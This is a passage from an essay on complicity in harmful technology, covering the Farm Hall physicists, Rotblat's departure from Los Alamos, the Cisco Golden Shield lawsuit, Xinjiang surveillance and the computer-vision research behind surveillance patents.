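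Hearings ended in May 2026, and the court had planned to rule on 3 December. According to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026), it will now rule on 17 February 2027 because the judges need more time for drafting. One of the defence lawyers, Per E Samuelson, told Johansson (2026), in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, that he considered anything but a full acquittal unthinkable. Swedish law does not require purpose, and a person can act with intent if he realises that a result is likely and is indifferent to it. When the prosecutors brought the charges, they said that the two men had understood how the army fought or had at least been indifferent. If the court convicts on the basis of indifference, it will have applied a lower standard than knowledge.

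### Where guilt and blame part

Legal and moral judgements differ most over the Farben directors whom the court excused for using forced labour. The majority accepted that they knew about it but acquitted them because the government had imposed the system. Hebert's evidence that they welcomed each new source of workers is directly relevant to their moral blame. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, they had knowledge and made a real contribution, and their freedom was limited but far from absent, so their acquittal shows little about how much blame they deserved.

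Blame also extends to people who avoided finding out. Lepora and Goodin blame contributors who should have known about the wrongdoing, whereas courts generally require actual knowledge, or at least facts from which they can infer it. A manager who asks no questions and keeps no records is therefore safer in court than one whose security staff take careful minutes. This is a reason to legally require suppliers to investigate how customers use their products, since otherwise careful companies create evidence against themselves.

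Courts can also punish people more severely than their moral guilt warrants. If Weinbacher never read the travel report, he was hanged for no more than a lack of curiosity. Criminal courts require proof partly to prevent that outcome, and loosening their standard to match the moral one would be a mistake.

The law mostly does not reach junior staff. Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that Sehm and the firm's stenographers had admitted to knowing more than his client did, and that nobody had charged them. Prosecutors were right not to charge them, because the staff could have done little to stop the gas and it was dangerous to talk. But a bookkeeper who has read such a report and keeps doing the accounts still has to ask himself whether he should stay.

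## Physicists in Germany and at Los Alamos

Physicists who worked on nuclear fission during the Second World War had more choice than the clerks of Tesch and Stabenow. Their skills were scarce, and on the Allied side they could resign without risking their lives. Yet Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, for reasons of conscience. He went home in December 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. The German physicists had worked for Hitler's government, but several of them said after the war that they had never wanted to give him a bomb. Comparing them with Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed helps show how far a just cause, or a decision to leave, changes a scientist's responsibility.

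### The German uranium project

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Immediately after the war began, the German army's ordnance office took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics and made it the centre of a programme on the economic and military uses of fission (Walker 2014, *Eine Waffenschmiede*). Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, managed the institute. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist left in Germany, began as an adviser and became the institute's director in 1942.

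A bomb could use either uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which builds up inside a nuclear reactor. A reactor, which the Germans called a "uranium engine", was dual use because it could supply both power and an explosive. According to Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), Heisenberg's protégé Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the army as early as 1940 that a reactor could breed fuel for a weapon. He had picked the wrong element, but another physicist, Fritz Houtermans, named the right one in 1941.

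In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* gives this estimate in its introduction. The regime expected the war to be over by then and needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons, so it did not start a crash programme. Small-scale reactor work continued, but no German reactor sustained a chain reaction during the war.

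Gottstein, a German physicist writing in 2016, thinks this outcome pleased Heisenberg because it spared him from choosing between joining a large bomb project and risking his life by refusing. If so, nobody knows what Heisenberg would have chosen, and he may not have known either.

### The story the prisoners told

In July 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and listened to them through hidden microphones. Eight had worked on the uranium project, Hahn had played a small part in it, and Max von Laue had played none.

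On 6 August the officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and he needed a good deal of alcohol to calm down. The others refused to believe the news until the nine o'clock broadcast confirmed it. They then began explaining to one another why Germany had failed to build a bomb.

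They gave conflicting explanations. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe this, though he was thankful they had failed. Later that night Erich Bagge, a younger member of the project, called Weizsäcker's claim "absurd". Walther Gerlach, who had run the programme in its last phase, went to his room and sobbed. Rittner compared him to a defeated general. Gerlach also warned Hahn that they must not admit in front of the English officers that they ought to have tried harder.

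By the next day Weizsäcker had a version suitable for the public. He told Laue that history would record that the Germans had developed a working reactor under Hitler while the Americans and the English built "this ghastly weapon of war". The Germans had no working reactor, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had started one in December 1942. On 8 August the ten men agreed on a memorandum saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany.

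Laue called the physicists' story the *Lesart*, German for a version or reading. In a 1959 letter, he recalled that it grew out of conversation at the table, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. He heard nobody mention an ethical point of view. Over a few days, the physicists went from saying that they could not build a bomb to saying that they had not wanted to.

Fear and self-interest probably both contributed to the story. Gerlach expected people at home to accuse the physicists of sabotage, and several others hoped to work with the British and Americans. Ryan Dahn's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) is more sympathetic and treats the story as the product of shock and captivity rather than calculated deception.

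### What historians make of it

Robert Jungk brought the story to a wide public in 1956 with his book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, which held that the German physicists had actively kept the bomb from Hitler. Jungk had relied on interviews with Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, and late in life he called the book an example of wishful thinking. The journalist Thomas Powers revived the argument in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), which portrays Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb.

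Mark Walker, whose 1989 book is still the standard history, found no such resistance. Officials and scientists believed that nobody could finish a nuclear weapon before the end of a war they expected to win quickly, so the physicists had no need to conspire to stop it. David Cassidy, Heisenberg's biographer, also rejects Powers's account. At the other extreme, Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg was morally equivalent to the worst of the Nazis.

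Part of the dispute is over whether Heisenberg secretly knew how to make a bomb and could have held the knowledge back. A calculation he made on the evening of 6 August bears on this question. Hahn asked him how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Heisenberg reasoned that the explosion would take about 80 rounds of fission, each doubling the number of neutrons, and that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions. Because neutrons wander at random, he multiplied 6 by the square root of 80 and got a radius of about 54 centimetres. He put the weight at about a ton.

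A sphere of uranium that size would weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms. Heisenberg's arithmetic was wrong, and so was his method. A bomb requires neutrons to cause new fissions faster than they escape from the uranium, and he had left escape out. He told Hahn that he had never worked the problem out, and Bernstein and Cassidy believe him.

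This is strong evidence against the claim that the Germans knew how to build a bomb and chose not to. It is weaker evidence about what Heisenberg wanted, because he had no reason to do the calculation if he was glad to be working on a reactor. Eight days later he outlined a proper calculation for his colleagues, so he could probably have done it during the war if he had tried.

The transcripts are not enough to establish the physicists' motives. The British transcribed only the passages they thought important, mostly about bomb physics, and reused the discs. With few exceptions, only the English translation survives. Powers, Rose and two of the former prisoners all found support in the transcripts for their accounts. Walker's explanation remains the most convincing because it does not depend on trusting what anybody said at Farm Hall. The physicists' advice to Speer and the size of the programme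 both support it.

No German bomb killed anyone, so the German physicists were not complicit in a nuclear attack. That does not make them admirable, since the difficulty of building a bomb did more than their scruples to keep them from helping Hitler. Gerlach had told Nazi officials that a politician who possessed a reactor could achieve anything he wanted. He was offering the regime power, whether or not he thought of the reactor as a weapon.

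### Lessons for later researchers

The physicist Talia Weiss read the transcripts while looking for her first jobs and published her conclusions in *Scientific blinders* (2019). She rejects the excuse that the men were only building a reactor. She argues that working for the regime signalled support for it, and that the reactor would have produced plutonium. If Germany had won the war, it would have had time to build a bomb for a later war.

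In her view, enthusiasm for physics blinded them. When Gerlach asked what they had been working for, Hahn listed technical aims, such as building an engine and calculating the weight of atoms, but did not mention the war or the Nazi Party. She thinks moral questions came up at Farm Hall as if for the first time in five years of working together. She extends the lesson to researchers in artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. Engineers who develop facial recognition, for example, may be making tools that repressive governments will buy, so they have some obligation to consider what their work will do. People starting out face the most pressure not to ask such questions, and may feel they cannot turn down an exciting post. She suggests that scientists ask whether they want to contribute to a culture of complacency or of questioning.

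Her advice is sensible, but the transcripts don't fully support her diagnosis. The eavesdroppers mostly kept the technical talk, so the physicists may look more single-minded than they were. The moral question also seems to have come up before. Bagge recalled that at a meeting in September 1939, someone said it was an open question whether one ought to do such a thing. The physicist Walther Bothe stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Weizsäcker remembered that half the people there were opposed. If Bagge was right, the German physicists had a chance to discuss the question at the start and let a forceful colleague end the discussion, so a culture of questioning would have to do more than raise the question once.

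### Why Rotblat left

Heisenberg told Hahn that the Allied physicists' position was different because they considered Hitler a criminal. Most people would agree. Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Liverpool whose wife was trapped in occupied Poland, had begun thinking about the bomb in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In a 1985 memoir he rejected this argument, because he had come to think that Hitler might well have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker, whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

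Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944. That March, he recalled, he heard General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him because the Soviet Union was then an ally and was doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat wrote this down four decades later, but Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge of the project.

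Late that year James Chadwick, who headed the British scientists, told Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave. The security chief at Los Alamos then produced a file accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that some of the accusations were false and was allowed to go, on condition that he did not discuss his reasons. He told his colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom the Germans had already murdered.

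Before leaving, he had asked other scientists why they were staying. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would work, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait. Others argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A few disliked the project but feared that quitting would damage their careers. He believed all of these scientists had a social conscience, but thought they were a minority. Most, he wrote, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

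Only the argument about saving American lives was a new justification. The Allies had hoped never to use the bomb as long as its purpose was to deter Germany, but using it to end the war with Japan meant dropping it on people. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Some historians still defend the decision to drop them as the least bad way to end the war. But a physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler could not use that reason to justify helping to bomb Japan.

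The original fear of a German bomb was mistaken, since Germany had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. As Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out, the American project turned out to have none to deter. The early volunteers could not have known this, so the mistake does not make them blameworthy, but their responsibility changed when the evidence did. An Allied intelligence mission had found by November 1944 that there was no German bomb, though few people at Los Alamos would have heard. By 8 May 1945 everyone knew that Germany had surrendered, yet the work went on faster than before. Robert Wilson, a physicist who had joined out of fear of the Nazis, half considered leaving then, but he stayed and regretted it.

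Unlike the German physicists, the Allied physicists therefore had a just cause for starting work on the bomb, but that cause justified only the work that served it.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Some of the scientists who stayed on the project tried to influence how the government used the bomb. The most organised were at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where they had finished most of their work by 1945 and had time to think.

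James Franck, a German refugee who had won a Nobel Prize, chaired a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its members included Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. In their report, finished on 11 June 1945, they argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because other countries knew the basic science. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the world's trust in America, start an arms race, and ruin the chance of international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. They based their case mainly on these consequences and wrote little about the people who would die in a Japanese city.

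Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, left it for Stimson with a covering note that pointed out its omissions, including the lives that would be lost if the war went on. On 1 June, an advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then considered the alternatives and reported on 16 June that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

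Szilard next wrote a petition to President Truman, and 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. The petition went through military channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, when his office passed it to Stimson's. The order to bomb had already gone out on 25 July, and Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, almost certainly never saw the petition.

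The obstruction mattered, but probably less than the timing of the scientists' request, which came after they had given the government almost everything it needed from them. Their colleagues were also divided. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, the most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Some may have taken this to include bombing a real target. Only 2 per cent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether.

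### Whether leaving made a difference

Rotblat's departure did not slow the bomb, and he had not expected it to. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) used the case to reject the replaceability argument's conclusion that Rotblat might as well have stayed. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also worked on AI, was speaking to an audience that included many people who work on AI. He had met a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When asked why he worked there, the man mentioned a nice house and car.

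In the passage on Rotblat reproduced in *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*, Nielsen concedes that the argument is tempting but contends that Rotblat's private moral thinking eventually led to the Pugwash Conferences. Starting in 1957, the conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev both credited them with reducing the danger. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Nielsen concludes that moral choices can matter because they can lead to later changes that nobody can anticipate.

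Rotblat's story is a good counterexample to the idea that a choice matters only through its immediate effect, but it is less clear that his leaving led to Pugwash. Unlike the people who have resigned publicly from AI companies, he left in silence, so his example could not move anyone at the time. Hiroshima and his later work on the fallout from hydrogen bomb tests did at least as much as leaving to make him a campaigner. Szilard stayed until the end and also went to the first Pugwash meeting. Other scientists who had built the bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists to control it within months of Hiroshima, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Rotblat's case therefore does not prove that people who leave do more good than people who stay.

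Leaving Los Alamos changed what Rotblat was responsible for. He remained answerable for his earlier research in Liverpool, which had helped persuade the British that a bomb was possible, but he contributed nothing during the seven months when he no longer shared the project's purpose. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, that counts in his favour even though his leaving did not delay the bomb.

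Staying on a project in order to influence it is a respectable alternative to leaving, but an insider may go on believing that he is a restraint long after he has stopped being one. *Strange Stability* (2026), a discussion of a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, describes Cold War experts who argued for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. Advising the government brought them power and money.

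### The Manhattan Project in the AI debate

Commentators in 2026 have drawn opposite lessons from this history. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a Common Dreams opinion piece of 4 December 2026, argues that scientists have considerable influence and agency, and therefore "a profound moral and political responsibility". The Chicago petition suggests, however, that their influence was greatest before they had delivered the weapon. NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* likens the worries of AI engineers to those of the bomb's makers, who it says were deeply concerned almost from the start. Rotblat remembered most of his colleagues as much less troubled.

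In November 2026 Tallarita, in *Why would anyone build it?*, compared the physicists' reasons for carrying on, as recorded by the historian Richard Rhodes, with those of people now working towards superintelligent AI. He found them "eerily similar" and expects that superintelligent AI, like the atomic bomb, will very probably be built if it is possible. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, has welcomed the parallel and urged Western researchers to build AI weapons to stay ahead of China. Project Ploughshares' *AI's Oppenheimer moment?* criticises his argument for avoiding the question of accountability.

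Rebecca Gibbons thinks comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project is harmful. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), she notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year. She accepts one part of the analogy, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. But a president who launches a missile causes harm directly, while the harm from releasing an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it on a large scale.

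Her distinction matters for responsibility as well as for policy. The physicists at Los Alamos were building one device for one customer, and by the summer of 1945 they knew roughly how that customer meant to use it. The developer of a general model knows much less about its users, so the comparison with Los Alamos fits poorly there, though it fits better when a company adapts a model for a particular army.

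The idea of a race is the most suspect part of the analogy. The Allied physicists were racing a German programme that had never really started, and they learned this only because their governments had sent people to look. Rotblat also knew what news would make him stop working on the bomb. Engineers who work on military AI because a rival country is building it should be able to say what evidence would make them stop, and who is looking for it.

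## Surveillance in China and the research behind it

Responsibility for surveillance in China is spread more widely than responsibility for the atomic bomb was at Los Alamos. The police bought their systems from many Chinese and foreign companies, whose engineers drew on publicly available research. Some of that research came from university laboratories whose members might never have thought about China. When the police use these systems to imprison someone, the suppliers are presumably less to blame than the police, and the researchers less than the suppliers, but it is less obvious why.

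### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the 1990s. The Chinese Communist Party outlawed it in 1999, and police have since detained and tortured many of its members. In 2011, members and their relatives sued Cisco, a Californian maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. They said the company had helped the police find believers by building the Golden Shield, a national surveillance and internet censorship system.

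No court ever tested the plaintiffs' allegations. Justice Sonia Sotomayor set them out in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), assuming they were true because Cisco had asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial. According to the plaintiffs, the Party wanted to track believers online, but Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build the tool, so officials invited American companies to propose designs. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco promised in its Chinese marketing material to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that it called the movement's members "viruses" in internal files.

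The plaintiffs say that after Cisco won the work, its engineers in the United States built software that analysed patterns in believers' internet use, so that the police could identify individuals and watch their traffic in real time. Cisco later added video surveillance, which the police combined with face recognition to pick out believers at protests. Staff in San Jose continued to support and upgrade the system. Officials used the system's information about prisoners' families to threaten the prisoners into renouncing their faith.

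Cisco denies customising anything for repression. It says it sold China the same standard equipment it sells everywhere and followed American export rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief on Cisco's side, also describes Cisco's sales to China as lawful sales of networking hardware and software.

Some evidence outside the lawsuit supports the plaintiffs. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, describes company presentations that the Associated Press reviewed. One from 2008 said that Cisco's products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web, and others described that material as a "threat". The presentations strongly suggest that Cisco's sales staff knew what the customer wanted, though they do not prove that the engineers delivered what was promised.

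The dispute over customisation matters more than the dispute over knowledge. If Cisco sold only standard routers, its position was like that of Tesch and Stabenow, whose insecticide had ordinary uses, and its responsibility depends on what it knew. If its engineers wrote software to recognise believers, it was closer to the consultants whom Reagle treats as co-principals. Its continuing support would add to its responsibility, as it did for Dehomag, which serviced the punch-card machines it leased. The plaintiffs' claim that Chinese engineers could not have built the system alone also weakens the replaceability argument, although other American firms might have taken the contract.

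### How the Supreme Court ended the case

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court said judges could, very cautiously, allow new kinds of suit under it. In 2023 an appeals court applied the knowledge standard and let the case against Cisco go ahead.

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that only Congress may create a right to sue, and that such suits always touch on foreign policy. She concluded that the class of new suits the court had imagined in 2004 was "a null set". Without a right to sue over a violation, there is also no right to sue a company for helping with it. One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection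 Act of 1991, which applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight of the nine justices held that this word does not cover people who only help the torturer.

Suppliers of surveillance technology now face little legal risk from foreign victims in American federal courts. Few plaintiffs had ever won a judgment under the 1789 law, but some had obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, as Barrett noted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cisco Slams The Door on ATS* (2026), a post on a law blog, observes that businesses will no longer have to choose between paying to settle and risking a trial. The court left open three eighteenth-century kinds of claim, concerning ambassadors, safe conducts and piracy, none of which covers a company that equips the police. David Scheffer, who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the ruling prevented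 any effective examination of the claims under federal law.

Barrett's concern about foreign policy has some merit, because ruling against Cisco would have required an American judge to find that the Chinese authorities had broken international law. But it has no bearing on whether Cisco did wrong, only on which institution should judge. Barrett suggested that the political branches or "other international actors" might provide redress. France has done something like this by prosecuting Lafarge. The American government is less likely to pursue Cisco, since the Associated Press found that both Republican and Democratic administrations had encouraged the companies that built China's surveillance systems.

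### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, is the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. By most estimates, the authorities detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims there from 2017, in camps that the government called vocational training centres. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

Police scan identity cards at checkpoints on roads and at the entrances to markets and housing estates, while a camera compares each person's face with the photograph on the card. Some gates also record the identifying codes of passing phones. Elsewhere, cameras search crowds. Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and engineers train it so that two pictures of the same person produce nearly the same numbers. The software compares the numbers for each new face with those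 for people on a watch list and alerts an officer when they are close enough. If the police accept looser matches, they catch more of the people they want but also stop more people by mistake. Engineers can also train a program to use these numbers to sort people by sex, age or ethnicity.

These records go into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database developed by the state-owned electronics group CETC. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officers used with the platform. The app prompted them to investigate people for using too much electricity, driving a car registered to someone else, or having any of 51 network tools on their phones, including WhatsApp. Much of the logic appeared to be simple if-then rules. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials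 sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

Officials did not need any AI research to write a rule about electricity bills. Research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, made it possible to recognise large numbers of people without stopping them. The officials who wrote the rules and the engineers who coded them therefore carry blame that computer vision researchers do not share.

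Hikvision, the world's largest maker of security cameras, belongs to the same state-owned group as the platform's developer. It won five large police projects in Xinjiang, one of which called for face-recognition cameras at the entrances to 967 mosques, according to IPVM, an American firm that researches the surveillance industry. In 2019 IPVM found Hikvision advertising a camera that could tell whether a passer-by was Uyghur, and Hikvision removed the page. The company hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, to review the five projects. Hikvision reported his conclusion that it had not entered into them intending to take part in abuses and had not knowingly committed abuses itself. Neither finding settles whether Hikvision was complicit by knowingly helping the police commit abuses. It would need a very good explanation of what it thought cameras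 at mosque entrances were for during a campaign against Muslims.

SenseTime sells software rather than cameras. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded it with colleagues in 2014. In 2017 it set up a joint venture in Xinjiang with a local security company, and it sold its share in 2019. The US Treasury restricted American investment in SenseTime in 2021, saying that it had developed programs that could identify Uyghurs. The company called the accusation unfounded. SenseTime had no part in the venture's work after the sale, but it remains responsible for what the venture had already supplied.

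### The papers on Uyghur faces

In 2018 a journal owned by the publisher Wiley printed a paper on algorithms trained with photographs of students to distinguish Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. Most of the researchers worked in China, and one was at Curtin University in Australia. Four other researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper in September 2019. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, pressed publishers about many other papers that used the faces or DNA of Chinese minorities.

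Wiley at first refused to retract the paper, saying that it was about a technology and not its applications. It retracted the paper in 2021, citing concerns about the data behind the work, not how police might use it. Springer Nature also withdrew genetic studies of Chinese minorities over doubts about consent.

Consent is an odd ground for a campaign about surveillance, because even if every student in the photographs had agreed to their use, the algorithm would have worked just as well on Uyghurs who had not consented. Researchers also disagree about whether consent is needed. In a *Nature* survey of people who work on face recognition, only 40 per cent thought they needed informed consent from those in a dataset, and nearly 20 per cent thought they could use any photograph they found online, ID Tech Wire reported.

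Wiley's distinction between a technology and its application is a good defence of a general method but a poor defence of this paper, because an algorithm that sorts Uyghur faces from others is already close to an application. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had screened faces 500,000 times in one month to see whether they were Uyghur. Before accepting such a paper, an editor could reasonably have asked the researchers who else would want the result.

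### From conference papers to patents

Most papers in computer vision do not mention Uyghurs or the police. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure how much of this general work is used in surveillance. They took papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and used an existing database to find the patents that cited them. They found more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. Manual checks showed that over 99 per cent of the database's links were correct, and that it contained 78 per cent of the links it should have.

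In one of two analyses, six people closely read 100 papers and 100 patents and recorded what kind of data each technology extracted. Ninety per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, and about two-thirds of the documents concerned human bodies or body parts. Only 1 per cent dealt solely with things other than humans. The readers also noticed that authors often wrote "objects" when they meant people. One paper on classifying objects did not mention humans in its text, but "person" appeared in tiny print among the classes in a figure.

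Kalluri and colleagues searched the whole collection of patents by computer for words that suggested surveillance. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one such word.

| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that a patent later cited | 664 | 2,327 |
| Share of those papers cited in surveillance patents | 50% | 79% |
| Approximate number of papers | 330 | 1,840 |

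The number of papers behind surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. The United States produced more of them than the next several countries combined, and China came second. Abeba Birhane, one of the lead researchers, works at Trinity College Dublin, which lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top three institutions. The fifth is the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where SenseTime's founder taught.

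The search words are the weakest part of the study. They include "facial recognition", "prisoner" and "surveillance", but also "hand", "office", "street", "purchase" and "ad", so a patent for a shopping website or a car that brakes for pedestrians could qualify. The team inspected ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable ones, but its definition of surveillance covers almost any collection of data that could be linked to a person. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, used a narrower category, limited to algorithms that could monitor individuals or groups, and noted that even these often have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging friends in photographs.

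The counting method also affects the trend. Most of the fivefold rise comes from growth in the total number of papers cited by patents, which more than tripled. The increase from 50 to 79 per cent may also be partly arithmetic, because a paper cited by more patents has more chances of being linked to surveillance. If each citing patent had a 30 per cent chance of containing one of the words, a paper with one citing patent would have a 30 per cent chance of a link and a paper with five would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵), even if the patents were no more concerned with surveillance than before. However, the study also undercounts, because the database missed about a fifth of the links and the computer could search only the abstracts of some patents.

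A citation in a patent proves that the applicant or a patent examiner thought the paper relevant. It does not prove that the invention depended on the paper, that anyone built the invention, or that the police bought it, let alone that someone used it to commit a wrong. Kalluri and colleagues argue that their findings can't be excused as unforeseen misuse, because they studied what authors and inventors themselves wrote. That is fair for a paper that advertises its success at tracking pedestrians, but less fair for a paper on image edges that an inventor cited fifteen years later, since the stated purpose is then the inventor's.

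The study does show that surveillance, broadly defined, is a common use of this research. Of the institutions with at least ten patented papers, 74 per cent had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. A vision researcher who says that such uses are a rare abuse by outsiders is probably mistaken, and since 2025 she has been able to check this easily.

### Military money and "basic" research

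The American government is open about some of the uses it has in mind. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined the US Department of Defense's calls for academic grant applications between 2007 and 2023. They collected 46,175 federal calls, narrowed them to 7,187 documents from the department, and used search tools to choose which to read closely. They argue that the label "basic research", which officially means work with no specific application in mind, shelters researchers from moral questions about war.

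A 2024 fellowship called for "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Another programme called for work on laser sensing that could help aim field artillery. A "basic research" call on networked sensors was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the US Department of Defense, counted an autonomous military vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

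However, calls for proposals show only what officials hoped to fund, and applicants are good at using the funder's language to describe work they already wanted to do. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the contracts would go deeper. Not all military research is wrong, unless one accepts Forge's argument that weapons work always needs a special justification. But the calls are good evidence of what grant-holders were told. In Kutz's example, the pacifist Miriam said she only worked in the lab. A researcher who answered a call that mentions artillery cannot claim she had no warning of a military use.

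Two 2026 papers by AI researchers describe the same problem within their own field. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) borrow Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a system that harms others but does not direct it. They set aside blame and guilt and ask what researchers can do from their own positions. They suggest refusing military money where possible, forming unions, and supporting protests such as the one by Microsoft staff over the company's work for Israeli intelligence. They add that a tenured professor can risk more than an international student.

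Setting blame aside probably makes the subject easier to discuss in a laboratory, but it also makes the term "implicated" too broad. The term covers both an engineer who tuned Hikvision's ethnicity camera and a student who benefits from a well-funded field, without distinguishing between them.

*Abstracted Away* draws on 16 hours of recorded discussions among the three doctoral and graduate students who wrote it. They recall reading the study by Kalluri and colleagues in their first month, while news reports described armies using computer vision, and say they were sickened to learn that people could turn benign work to oppression. Older colleagues encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same technologies, which they took to mean that the technologies themselves were inevitable. They think researchers learn to distance themselves emotionally from harm to keep working. Their discussions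 cannot show how common this experience is, but Rotblat described something similar at Los Alamos.

### Whether general knowledge can carry blame

Many scientists would reply that general knowledge has too many uses for anyone to blame the people who produce it. A method that finds people in a street scene can help a car stop for a child. Its author cannot control who uses it, and if she shares the blame when police use it in cameras, she should also share the credit when it saves a child. Blame spread over a whole field would mean little to anyone in it. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), who criticize military AI in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, call many AI algorithms innately dual-use, but advise governments to leave basic research alone and regulate explicit weapons work and military datasets instead.

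This reply is right about most authors of most papers, but not about an author who could foresee a particular wrong, or whose work left little for anyone else to do before the wrong could happen.

To be responsible, a researcher must foresee that her work will be used to do wrong, not only that it will be used. From the patent study, a vision researcher can foresee that companies will probably cite her work in connection with watching people, but much watching is harmless. The Uyghur paper is a different case. Its method had few obvious uses, and human rights groups had already described the police platform in Xinjiang by the time the paper was published. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, it is enough that the researchers should have found this out.

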